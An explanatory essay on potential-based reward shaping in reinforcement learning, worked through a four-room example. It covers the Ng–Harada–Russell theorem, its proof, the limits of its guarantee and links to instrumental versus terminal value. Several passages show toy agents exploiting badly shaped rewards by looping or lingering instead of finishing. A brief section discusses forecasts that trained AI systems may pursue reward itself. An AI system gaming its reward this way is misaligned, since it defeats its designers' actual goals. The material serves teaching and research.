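# Potential-based reward shaping and the line between derived and added terminal value

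## Rewards, values and the difference between means and ends

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Reward shaping adds extra reward for steps that lead towards the program's goal, in the hope that it will get there sooner. In potential-based reward shaping, the extra reward for a step is a difference between two numbers, one assigned to the state the step leads to and one to the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that extra reward of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and that any other additive form can change it in some environment.

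The theorem bears on the old philosophical distinction between wanting something for what it leads to and wanting it for itself. An extra reward seems to give an agent a new goal if it can change what the agent ought to do, and otherwise seems only to mark something as a useful step. Testing how far this interpretation holds takes both proofs and experiments, which require some terms to be defined first.

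### How a reinforcement learner works

In a reinforcement-learning problem, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Sutton and Barto (2018, chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes") call the problem a finite Markov decision process if it has finitely many states, actions and rewards, and if the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

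A building with four places can serve as an example. The agent begins at the start, S, where it can stay, go to a waypoint W, or go to a side room L. From W it can return to S or finish at the goal G, which ends the episode (one run of the task). From L it can stay or return to S. Every move succeeds. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, then r(W, finish) = 10 and every other reward is 0.

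The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, which is 0.9 in the building. Going straight from S through W to G gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that first goes into L and back gets the same 10 two steps later, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and an agent that stays at S forever gets 0.

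The choice of γ affects how well action values guide an agent to its goal. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the example of a row of cells with a goal at one end. At γ = 0, only the final step into the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every action in every cell has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't help it choose an action. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value. Likewise, in the building, without discounting, staying at S for one more step would not reduce the agent's return.

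A policy is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The policy can be a table in a small problem, but in a large one it is usually a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

Given a policy, each state has a value, which is the return to expect from that state onwards:

Vπ(s) = expected return from s, if the agent follows π

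Value depends on the policy as well as on the building. For an agent that picks among the available actions at random, the values work out at about 7.1 for W, 4.7 for S and 3.8 for L. Better policies give higher numbers, up to a ceiling. That ceiling is V*, the value under the best policy, and it satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γV*(s′)

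where s′ is the state that the action leads to. (If chance affected the moves, one would average over the possible next states.) In words, the worth of a state is the immediate reward for the best action there plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads.

For the building one can solve this by working backwards. Nothing follows G, so its value is 0. Finishing from W gives 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, so V*(W) = 10. From S the best move is to W, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 10, so V*(S) = 9. From L the best move is back to S, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 9, so V*(L) = 8.1. To be sure that no other action does better, one has to put a number on each action as well as each state. That number is the action value, Q:

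Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γVπ(s′)

It is the return from taking action a now and following π afterwards. The advantage is the difference between the two quantities:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average result from the same state. Under the best policy, no action has an advantage above zero, and the best actions have an advantage of exactly zero.

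| State | Action | Reward | Action value under the best policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −0.9 |
| S | go to W | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| S | go to L | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 | −1.71 |
| W | finish at G | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| W | return to S | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −1.9 |
| L | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 | −0.81 |
| L | return to S | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 |

No entry exceeds the value claimed for its state, so 10, 9 and 8.1 satisfy Bellman's equation. Sutton and Barto note that the equation has only one solution for a finite problem like this one, so these are the optimal values.

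All of this assumes a map of the building. A learning agent usually has none and must estimate the values from experience. Many systems split the work in two: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which keeps a running estimate V̂ of the value function. After each step the system computes

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

The temporal-difference error δ is the reward from a step plus the critic's discounted estimate for the new state, minus its estimate for the old state. Murphy notes that δ is also a one-sample estimate of the advantage. A positive δ raises the critic's estimate for the old state and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action.

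Suppose the critic starts at 0 everywhere and each update moves its estimate halfway to the target. On the first successful run, the step from S to W gives δ = 0 and changes nothing. The step from W to G gives δ = 10, and V̂(W) rises to 5. On the next run, the step from S to W gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Training now strengthens the move to W, even though that move has never brought a reward, because the goal's value has begun to spread back to the states that lead to it.

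### Means and ends

Everyday planning has the same structure. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket. They need to drive there, so they put their car keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and they take the keys out again. The keys haven't changed, but they were worth picking up only as a means of getting the chocolate.

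The keys had derived value, more commonly called instrumental value, which is the worth a thing has for an agent only because it leads to something else the agent values. Terminal value is the worth a thing has as an end in itself. We can tell them apart by changing the facts, or the agent's beliefs about them, while holding the agent's ends fixed. If a person giving penicillin to a sick sister learned that it would kill her, they would fight to keep it away from her. The drug's value to them would reverse, but they would value her life as much as before.

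Yudkowsky sees a difficulty with defining an end as something wanted regardless of its consequences. Most people would not save their sister if doing so would somehow destroy the Earth, yet it seems wrong to conclude that they never cared about her for her own sake. He therefore replaces the word "want" with a formal description of a simple decision-maker, in which outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but of different types, and a careful programmer would not substitute one for the other. Saving the sister and destroying the Earth are then parts of a single outcome with a low utility, which resolves the difficulty. In this scheme, derived value is only a shortcut in calculation, useful where a means reliably leads to an end, and the decision-maker should drop it where the means does not.

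In reinforcement learning, reward is usually taken to represent ends, and the value function the worth of means. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since values are only predictions of reward, but they add that decisions are based on values. In the building, every action at S gives a reward of 0, so the rewards alone cannot favour one action over another, and the value function is needed to pick out W. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, uses chess as an example. A player cares about keeping the queen only insofar as it helps to win. The reward function is then easy to write down (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position), and the queen's worth is captured by the value function.

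The chocolate case also applies here. If we wall up the door between W and G and leave every reward unchanged, V*(W) drops from 10 to 0, and V*(S) and V*(L) also drop to 0, so all of the waypoint's value was derived. If the designer had also given a reward for being at W, W would have kept some of its value after the door was walled up.

### What the translation leaves open

This translation applies to the training signal, and a network trained on that signal need not have the same ends. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, as part of the task it faces. In the actor–critic method, the reward enters only through δ, which sets how far and in which direction training adjusts the parameters. The actor need not receive the reward as an input or consult the critic when it acts, so the critic, the one component that explicitly tracks derived value, may play no part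 in the finished policy.

A network that has learned to go from S to W to G every time might have G as its goal, or the reward it receives there, or both W and G. It might also have no real goal, just a habit of taking certain doors. All four possibilities give a return of 9 on every run, so the training signal cannot distinguish between them.

Researchers disagree about which possibility to expect. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both, and argues against assuming that training produces such an agent. (A later note limits the argument to one family of methods, to which the actor–critic scheme above is closely related.) *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes competing forecasts for powerful AI systems. Some people expect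 these systems to pursue reward for its own sake, others expect a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these forecasts are justified in the same way, because an AI with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. This shared justification is a good reason to take them all seriously but doesn't help much in choosing among them.

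### Why designers add reward

If winning is the only thing that matters, the obvious choice is to reward only winning, but the agent may then almost never receive a reward. Researchers call this sparse reward, which Murphy describes as a reward of 0 for almost all states and actions.

The four-place building is an easy case. An agent that chooses at random reaches G after 12 steps on average, while the best policy takes 2. But suppose the goal lay at the end of a corridor of twenty rooms, each with one door onward and one door back to the first room. An agent choosing doors at random would need about 2.1 million choices, on average, to reach it. If the critic starts at 0 everywhere, δ is 0 on every step before the one that reaches the goal, so the agent learns nothing from those steps.

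So designers reward progress. A small reward for each room further along the corridor would give the agent something to learn from within its first few steps. Murphy describes shaping as a way to add prior knowledge about what good states look like, with a new reward r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the shaping term.

Extra rewards based on sound knowledge may still produce bad behavior. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the game. Sutton and Barto warn against adding such rewards at all. They write that a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them even when doing so loses the game. They prefer to put the designer's knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value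 function.

In these cases, the designer has written into the reward a number that belongs in the value function. The mistake is easy to make because both are numbers on the same scale and the designer has them in mind together. Van Roy calls it conflating reward with value, or means with ends. It is probably common, since Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether hand-written or learned, often mix means with ends.

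Not every shaping term does this kind of damage. Two features of the building help to separate the harmless terms from the others. The door from W back to S lets an agent pass through the waypoint repeatedly, and the side room L lets it linger in a place that leads to no new room. An extra reward at the waypoint or in the side room might keep an agent from ever finishing, depending on how the designer gives it. Ng and colleagues proved a theorem that distinguishes, for the best policy, extra rewards that add a new end from those that only point out a means.

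A theorem about best policies does not establish whether a trained network will come to pursue what the shaping term rewarded as part of its own goals, even where the term adds no new end to the task. The theorem ranks policies by their return, and a network that walks from S through W to G has a return of 9 whichever of those places it is trying to reach.

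## The proof that a difference of potentials adds no new end

Suppose the designer of the four-place building wants the agent to find the waypoint W sooner, and pays a state bonus of 3 each time the agent enters it. Going from S through W to the goal now has a return of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. But the agent can also walk back and forth between S and W and collect the bonus on every second step:

3 + 0.9² × 3 + 0.9⁴ × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

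The best policy now never finishes.

Ng and colleagues solve this by subtracting reward when the agent leaves W. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and the extra reward for a step is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Let Φ(W) = 3, with Φ = 0 everywhere else. Entering W then adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and leaving it subtracts 3 whichever door the agent takes. A trip from S to W and back adds 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 in total. Finishing from S is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as without the extra reward.

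The table gives the value of each action, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

| State | Action | No shaping | State bonus of 3 for entering W | Potential of 3 at W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | stay | 8.1 | 14.21 | 8.1 |
| S | go to W | 9 | 15.79 | 9 |
| S | go to L | 7.29 | 12.79 | 7.29 |
| W | finish at G | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| W | return to S | 8.1 | 14.21 | 5.1 |
| L | stay | 7.29 | 12.79 | 7.29 |
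| L | return to S | 8.1 | 14.21 | 8.1 |

With the state bonus, returning to S is worth more than finishing (14.21 versus 10). The potential subtracts 3 from the value of both actions at W and leaves every other value unchanged, so the agent makes the same choice in each state as it did without shaping.

### The two halves of the theorem

A shaping term F can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. It is potential-based if there is some function Φ from states to numbers such that, for every step,

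F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Fix the states, the actions and the discount factor. The theorem then has two halves:

- If F is potential-based, then for every set of transition probabilities and every original reward r, the policies that are best for r + F are the same as the policies that are best for r.
- If F is not potential-based, then there are some transition probabilities and some original reward r for which no policy that is best for r + F is best for r.

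The first half of the theorem, sufficiency, holds in all environments, while the second, necessity, establishes only that a shaping reward that is not a difference of potentials changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. The course notes *Inverse RL* state these quantifiers, and much of what the theorem can show about ends depends on them.

According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus established a result similar to the first half in 1975, under the name "transformation method", and Ng and colleagues proved it again in 1999 and added the converse.

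### Why a potential-based term changes nothing

Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the whole run, the shaping term contributes

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) in the second and third brackets, and so on down the line. Sums that collapse like this are known as telescoping sums. After T steps only two terms remain:

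γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ has an upper and a lower limit, the first of these shrinks to nothing as the run goes on. If the run ends, the first term drops out as long as the final state has a potential of 0, as G does here. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on Φ in episodes of finite length. Either way,

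shaped return from s = original return from s − Φ(s)

The deduction depends only on the starting state s, so the agent's later actions don't affect it. This remains true after averaging over chance events, so every policy's value at s drops by the same amount, Φ(s), and their ranking doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues reached the same result by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation for the original problem and rearranging the terms. This gives Bellman's equation for the shaped problem, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. The identity also holds for any fixed policy. Since both Q and V fall by Φ(s), the advantage does not change. In the table, returning from W to S is 1.9 worse than finishing, with or without the potential. A policy that falls slightly short of the best one therefore falls short by the same amount after shaping, which matters because trained networks are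 rarely optimal.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that several conditions on a shaping term are equivalent. Among them are that adding the term never changes the set of best policies, that adding it never changes the order of any policies, and that every policy is optimal when the term is the agent's entire reward. An agent in the building that received only the shaping term for Φ(W) = 3 would have nothing to aim for, because its return from S would be 0 whether it finished, looped or stood still. That is a good reason to say that such a term adds no end, and a better one than the fact that the best policy stays the same, which could be an accident of a particular building.

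### Why no other additive term is safe everywhere

The converse needs a construction. Choose a state Z that the agent can never leave and where it collects nothing further, like the goal G. Take two other states, s and u, and compare going from s straight to Z with going by way of u. The shaping term pays F(s, Z) on the direct route, and F(s, u) + γF(u, Z) on the detour. The difference is

D = F(s, u) + γF(u, Z) − F(s, Z)

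If D is 0 for every choice of s and u, then F is potential-based: setting Φ(s) = −F(s, Z) turns the equation into F(s, u) = γΦ(u) − Φ(s). So if F is not potential-based, there must be some pair of states for which D isn't 0. Say D is positive. Now build an environment where the agent at s has only the two routes to choose from, and let the original reward be D/2 for the direct step and 0 for everything else. Under the original reward the direct route wins by D/2. The shaping term favours the detour by D, so under the shaped reward the detour wins by D/2. No policy is best for both. (If D is negative, the same argument works with the reward on the detour.)

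The remaining shaping terms give different rewards to two actions that lead from the same state to the same next state. These fail for a simpler reason, because the same conflict arises when the original reward favours the action with the smaller shaping reward by half the difference.

Let S be the start, W the detour and G the end. The state bonus of 3 at W adds 3 to the return on the detour and nothing on the direct route, so D = 3. In a different building, where a direct door from S to G gives a reward of 1.5 and finishing by way of W gives none, the agent should take the direct door. With the bonus, it goes through W instead, because 3 is more than 1.5. The potential of 3 at W adds 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 to the return on the detour, so the agent takes the direct door.

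The environment that exposes a bad term may be unrealistic. According to Jenner and colleagues, the original proof assumed that any state might lead to any other, so that environment could involve something like teleportation. A designer can often rule this out. In a grid of rooms, for example, the agent can only move between neighbours, even if the designer doesn't know where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based terms remain the only safe additive ones under much partial knowledge of this kind. Their main condition is that wherever a state could lead to two different places, the agent could have a separate action for each. The doors of the four-place building meet this condition. Their conclusion is slightly weaker than the 1999 version, since it establishes only that the set of best policies changes in some environment, and the old and new sets may overlap. Even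 so, a designer who uses any other additive term has no guarantee that the set will stay the same.

### The cycle test

The proofs suggest a way to check a shaping term without searching for a potential. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes the check for problems without discounting, which is to add up the extra rewards around any loop of states. If the term is potential-based, the total is always 0, because each state's potential is added once and subtracted once.

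Toryn Klassen's slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues give a simple example in which several states lie in a row, each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the end gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together give (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. The agent can repeat this without limit and eventually collect more than the goal's 100. If the designer instead gives the states potentials that rise by 3 along the row, the step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained, and the two steps together give −2, as they did before shaping. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaping to terms that were not potential-based. The standard example is a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles.

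With discounting, a potential-based term adds up to −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s) around a loop of n steps from a state s, which is 0 only if Φ(s) is 0. If Φ(W) = 3, the loop from W through S adds −3 + 0.9 × 2.7 = −0.57. If Φ(W) = −3, the same loop adds 0.57, but the agent has no reason to prefer repeating it forever, because the endless loop adds 0.57 / 0.19 = 3 in total and an agent that leaves W for the goal receives the same 3 at once. The test still works with discounting if it compares two routes with the same start, finish and number of steps, because a potential-based term adds the same total to both.

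Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount factor and use Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) as the shaping reward. If the agent's return is still discounted, this reintroduces a small state bonus. The reward differs from the correct formula by (1 − γ)Φ(next state), so a potential of 3 at W adds a bonus of 0.3 to the correct shaping term each time the agent enters W. In this building, the bonus doesn't change the best policy, but a potential above about 21 would make looping better than finishing.

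### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, but some are far more useful than others. Ng and colleagues suggested using a potential that approximates V*. If Φ equals V*, the shaped optimal value is V*(s) − V*(s) = 0 in every state.

If the potentials in the building are set to the optimal values (9 at S, 10 at W, 8.1 at L and 0 at G), each step's shaped reward equals its advantage under the best policy. Moving from S to W gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and finishing gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Going from S into L gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because a mistake immediately produces a negative reward, while a good move produces zero. Parr notes that value iteration, which repeatedly applies Bellman's equation to all the states, then converges in a single pass if it starts from zero.

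A designer who already knew V* would have no need to train anything, of course, so the practical question is whether rough estimates are good enough. Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1, there was no discounting, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise sent the agent in a random direction. They reasoned that an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per move, which gives the estimate

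Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares) / 0.8

A square eight steps from the goal has a potential of −10. Moving one square closer adds 1.25 to the usual reward of −1, so the agent gets 0.25 for a step toward the goal and −2.25 for a step away. The experiment compared learning with this potential, with half of it, and with no shaping.

In a second task the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential for an agent that had completed n subgoals was

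Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The formula treats the task as five equal legs, with the agent on average halfway along the current one. An agent with no flags has a potential of −0.9t, and one with two flags has −0.5t. They also tried a more carefully tuned estimate. Ng and colleagues reported that potentials of these kinds, based on distance and on subgoals, can substantially reduce learning time. These were small grids for which a person could write down a sensible estimate of V* in one line, so the tests are better evidence that a good potential helps than that good potentials are easy to find.

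The chess mistake from the last section was to put value into the reward. With Φ = V*, the potential-based form does this safely because it rewards only changes in value. Suppose the same values were instead given as bonuses for entering each state: 10 for W, 9 for S and 8.1 for L. Finishing from S would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, while walking between S and W for ever would be worth about 95. The best policy would therefore never reach the goal, even though the designer's estimates were perfect.

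The theorem also makes it harder to infer an agent's ends from its reward function. With Φ = V*, no step in the building has a positive reward, and walking through the door to the goal has a reward of 0. Yet the best policies are the same as when that step had a reward of 10, because potential-based shaping preserves the ordering of policies, and many different assignments of reward to steps produce the same ordering.

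Jenner and colleagues proved that, in a finite problem, every reward function is the sum of a potential-based part and a remainder, and that reward functions differing only by a potential-based term have the same remainder. This comes close to separating the means in a reward function from the ends. But the split depends on weights that someone has to assign to the states and steps, and different weights can give different remainders. It is therefore a useful convention for comparing reward functions, but it doesn't identify one remainder as the true statement of the agent's ends.

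### Passing the test does not make something a means

The theorem does not imply that every potential-based term expresses derived value, or that every other term adds terminal value.

The problem with the first part is that Φ is arbitrary. Suppose the designer gives the useless side room L a potential of 100, ten times the reward for finishing. The shaping term is then 90 for entering L, −10 for each step spent there, and −100 for leaving. Going in and straight out nets 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and entering and staying for ever also nets 0. The best policy still goes from S through W to the goal. The term passes the test, but it doesn't encode knowledge that L is a means to G, because L isn't one.

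In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to score an agent's progress, and use the score as the potential. They justify this by arguing that the model's scores can be wrong in any state without changing which policies are best. They checked this on a three-state problem with γ = 0.9, in which the agent gets 1 for reaching the last state and loses 0.1 each time it stays put. An adversarial potential, with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward, moved the optimal value of the first state from 0.9 to −5.05, but the best policy was still to go forward. The example is tiny, and it doesn't test the theorem exactly. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the formula gives the first state a shaped value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but they report 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state, which was never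 subtracted in the run.

Parr points out that a terrible potential can slow down learning and send the agent exploring in the wrong places. An agent in the building that has just received 90 for entering L may take a while to find out how much entering the room reduces its return. So a potential can be misleading about means and still be policy-invariant. Invariance shows that the term adds no end, but whether the term also encodes a means depends on how well Φ tracks V*, and the theorem puts no condition on that.

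If the door between W and G is walled up, as in the last section, V*(W) falls to 0, but the potential at W remains 3 because the designer set it as a fixed number. So Φ is at best a record of what someone once believed about W's derived value. The outdated potential does no lasting harm, because every policy that starts at S now has a return of 0 with or without it, and the agent has no reason to visit W. With the state bonus of 3, walking between S and W is still worth 15.8, so the agent has a reason to keep visiting W forever, even though the building has no way out.

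### Failing the test does not always change behaviour

The second part of the rule fails because necessity is a claim about some environment and some reward, which need not be the ones at hand. The simplest counterexample is to give the original reward twice. In the building, this adds an extra 10 for finishing, which is not potential-based. But doubling all the rewards doubles every return, so the policies keep the same order whatever the doors are like. The designer has only put more weight on an existing end. The term fails the test only because it would change which policy is best for an agent with some other reward.

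A state bonus of 1 for entering W is a harder case, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Finishing from S is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, and looping is worth 1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.3. At W, finishing brings 10 and going back to S brings at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a bonus of b, going back is worth as much as finishing when 0.9 × (9 + b) = 10, so the best policy changes once b exceeds about 2.1.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward preserve the set of best policies in a fixed environment. A change does so if one can assign a number Ψ to each state such that the expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(next state) equals Ψ(current state) for the originally best actions and is less than Ψ(current state) for all others. In effect, Ψ is the new optimal value function,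 and the condition requires the same actions to be best under the new reward. For the bonus of 1, the numbers 10 at S, 10 at W, 9 at L and 0 at G satisfy it. For the bonus of 3, Ψ(W) must be 10 because of the finishing move from W, and Ψ(S) must then be 12 because of the move from S to W. But going back from W to S would be worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than Ψ(W), so no suitable numbers exist.

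Potential-based terms always meet this condition, but so do many others. In a survey of shaping methods, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) also recognises terms outside the potential-based form that preserve the best policies. A designer who knows the environment and the reward exactly therefore has more freedom than the 1999 theorem suggests, but the guarantee holds for that environment and reward and may fail if either changes.

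In the original building, the best policy is the same with a bonus of 1 as without it, so the policy doesn't reveal whether the bonus has given the agent a new end. But suppose the reward for finishing falls from 10 to 4. Without the bonus, the agent should still finish, for a return of 3.6 from S. With it, finishing is worth 4.6 and looping is still worth about 5.3, so the agent does best to stay in the building. A minor end is hidden in the same way while a larger one outweighs it. On Yudkowsky's account, someone who would let their sister die to save the Earth does care about her, but one would have to change the stakes to see it in what they do. Failing the test shows that a term could act as an end of its own under some arrangement of doors and rewards.

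## Proofs about where the guarantee stops

Over a run of N steps, a potential-based term adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the agent's return. In the setting of the 1999 theorem, the agent can't influence either part, because the first shrinks to 0 as N grows and the second is fixed before the agent acts. If the agent can influence either part, or if it discounts at a rate other than γ, the potential gives it something extra to aim for. The four-place building can show four ways this happens. Any potential not mentioned below is 0.

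### When a run ends

In a run that stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains, and the agent can often influence which state it ends in. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a non-zero potential in a final state can therefore change the best policy.

In the last section, the useless side room L had a potential of 100, and this did no harm. But if the designer stops every run after ten steps, wherever the agent is, an agent in L at the cut-off keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 34.9, while finishing is still worth 9. Staying in L is better than finishing for any time limit up to 22 steps.

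The remedy is to count the potential as 0 in the state that ends the run, even if that state has a nonzero potential at other times. The last step in L then subtracts 100 and adds nothing back, which cancels the gain exactly. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that this makes the potential depend on time as well as state, since L has a potential of 100 during the run and 0 when the run ends there.

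The same problem can arise when a designer adds a constant to every reward. In an endless run, adding 1.2 to each step is potential-based, with Φ = −12 everywhere, because 0.9 × (−12) + 12 = 1.2. But a run that ends at G stops receiving the extra 1.2 per step. Finishing from W now gives 10 + 1.2 = 11.2, and walking around the building forever gives 1.2 / 0.1 = 12, so the best policy never finishes. The potential of −12 at the goal effectively subtracts 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 from the return for finishing, which is more than the original reward of 10.

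### When the agent plans only a few steps ahead

Let Φ(L) = 5 and Φ(W) = 3. An agent at S that looks one step ahead compares 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering L with 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for entering W, so it enters L. There it compares 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 for staying with −5 for leaving, so it stays. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never leaves. Its return is 4.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. The best policy still has a return of 9, as the theorem guarantees, but this agent doesn't look far enough ahead to find it.

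An agent that plans N steps ahead maximises the original rewards over those steps plus γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the state where the plan ends. With N = 2, an agent at S finishes, because finishing is worth 9 and ending in L is worth only 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. If the same agent starts in L, it stays there. The goal is three steps away, so the agent can only compare staying (4.05 − 5 = −0.95) with reaching W (0.81 × 3 − 5 = −2.57). With N = 3, it leaves L.

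If Φ equals V*, an agent can always act optimally by looking one step ahead. For a short-sighted agent, the potential stands in for all reward beyond its horizon, like the score a chess program assigns to the positions where its search stops. The theorem allows both accurate potentials, which guide such an agent to the goal, and inaccurate ones, which the agent pursues instead of the goal.

### When the discount factor changes

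Suppose the designer writes the shaping term with a discount factor γ, but the agent's return uses another, γ′. The term splits into two parts:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) = [γ′Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(next state)

The part in brackets is the correct potential-based term for γ′, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The rest is a state bonus. In Parr's case, the designer leaves out the discount factor, so γ = 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead has γ′ = 0, so its bonus is the full γΦ(next state).

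When potentials are large, a tiny mismatch between the agent's discount factor and the designer's can make the agent prefer staying in L to finishing. Let Φ(L) = 100 again, and suppose the designer assumed a discount factor of 0.9 but the agent uses 0.89. Each step in L now carries a bonus of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so staying there forever is worth 1 / 0.11 ≈ 9.09, compared with 8.9 for finishing.

A mismatch in the other direction causes trouble when potentials are negative, as they are when a designer bases them on distance from the goal. Let Φ be minus the number of steps to G, a sensible choice that gives W −1, S −2 and L −3. If the shaping term uses 0.9 and the agent discounts at 0.99, each step in L carries a bonus of (0.9 − 0.99) × (−3) = 0.27. Over an endless stay these bonuses are worth 27, while finishing is worth 9.99, so the best policy is to stay in L, the room furthest from the goal.

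### When the agent chooses where to start

Shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s), which can change an agent's preference between starting states but not between actions from the same state. Without shaping, starting at W is worth 10 and starting at S is worth 9. With Φ(W) = 3 and Φ(S) = 0, W is worth 7 and S is still worth 9, so an agent that could choose would start at S, further from the goal. An agent that starts at W loses 3 when it leaves but never gained 3 for arriving. If Φ equals V*, every start is worth 0, and the agent has no preference between starting next to the goal and starting in the side room.

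The designer can fix this by counting the choice of starting place as a step. If the agent begins in a lobby with a potential of 0 and walks to its starting place, choosing W is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 9 and choosing S is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, both the same as without shaping. Giving every possible start the same potential also works. If the start is picked by chance, no fix is needed, because shaping then lowers every policy's average return by the same amount, as Skalse and colleagues proved.

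### Which changes to a reward preserve what

So far, a change has counted as harmless if the best policies stay the same. A designer may also want any mistakes the agent makes to stay the same, or want to preserve how someone would rank different runs. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes preserve each of these in a fixed environment with endless runs. They treated any final state as one where the agent stays forever with no reward and a potential of 0.

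The noisy policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), so large mistakes are rarer than small ones, and a higher β makes mistakes rarer overall. Similarly, in the noisy comparisons, the judge picks the better of two runs more reliably when the difference in their returns is larger. A fragment is a finite stretch of a run. The last column of the table covers every change that meets the condition with Ψ from the last section. These changes keep the same actions best in one particular environment.

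| What has to stay the same | Any potential-based term | Potential-based term, equal potential at all starts | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of best policies | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Noisy policy | preserved | preserved | can change | can change |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | can change | preserved | preserved | can change |
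| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | can change | preserved | can change | can change |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | can change | can change | can change | can change |

An extra end that is too weak to change the best policy can still show up in the pattern of an agent's mistakes, provided that the agent errs in roughly the way the noisy policy does. In the building, turning back at W is 1.9 worse than finishing, so an agent with β = 1 turns back 13% of the time. This figure stays the same with any potential, because potentials don't affect advantages. The state bonus of 1 for entering W, which left the best policy unchanged, makes turning back only 1 worse than finishing, and the agent then turns back 27% of the time. A more careless agent would also turn back more often, but it would linger more in L as well, whereas the agent with the bonus lingers there slightly less (29% of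 the time instead of 31%).

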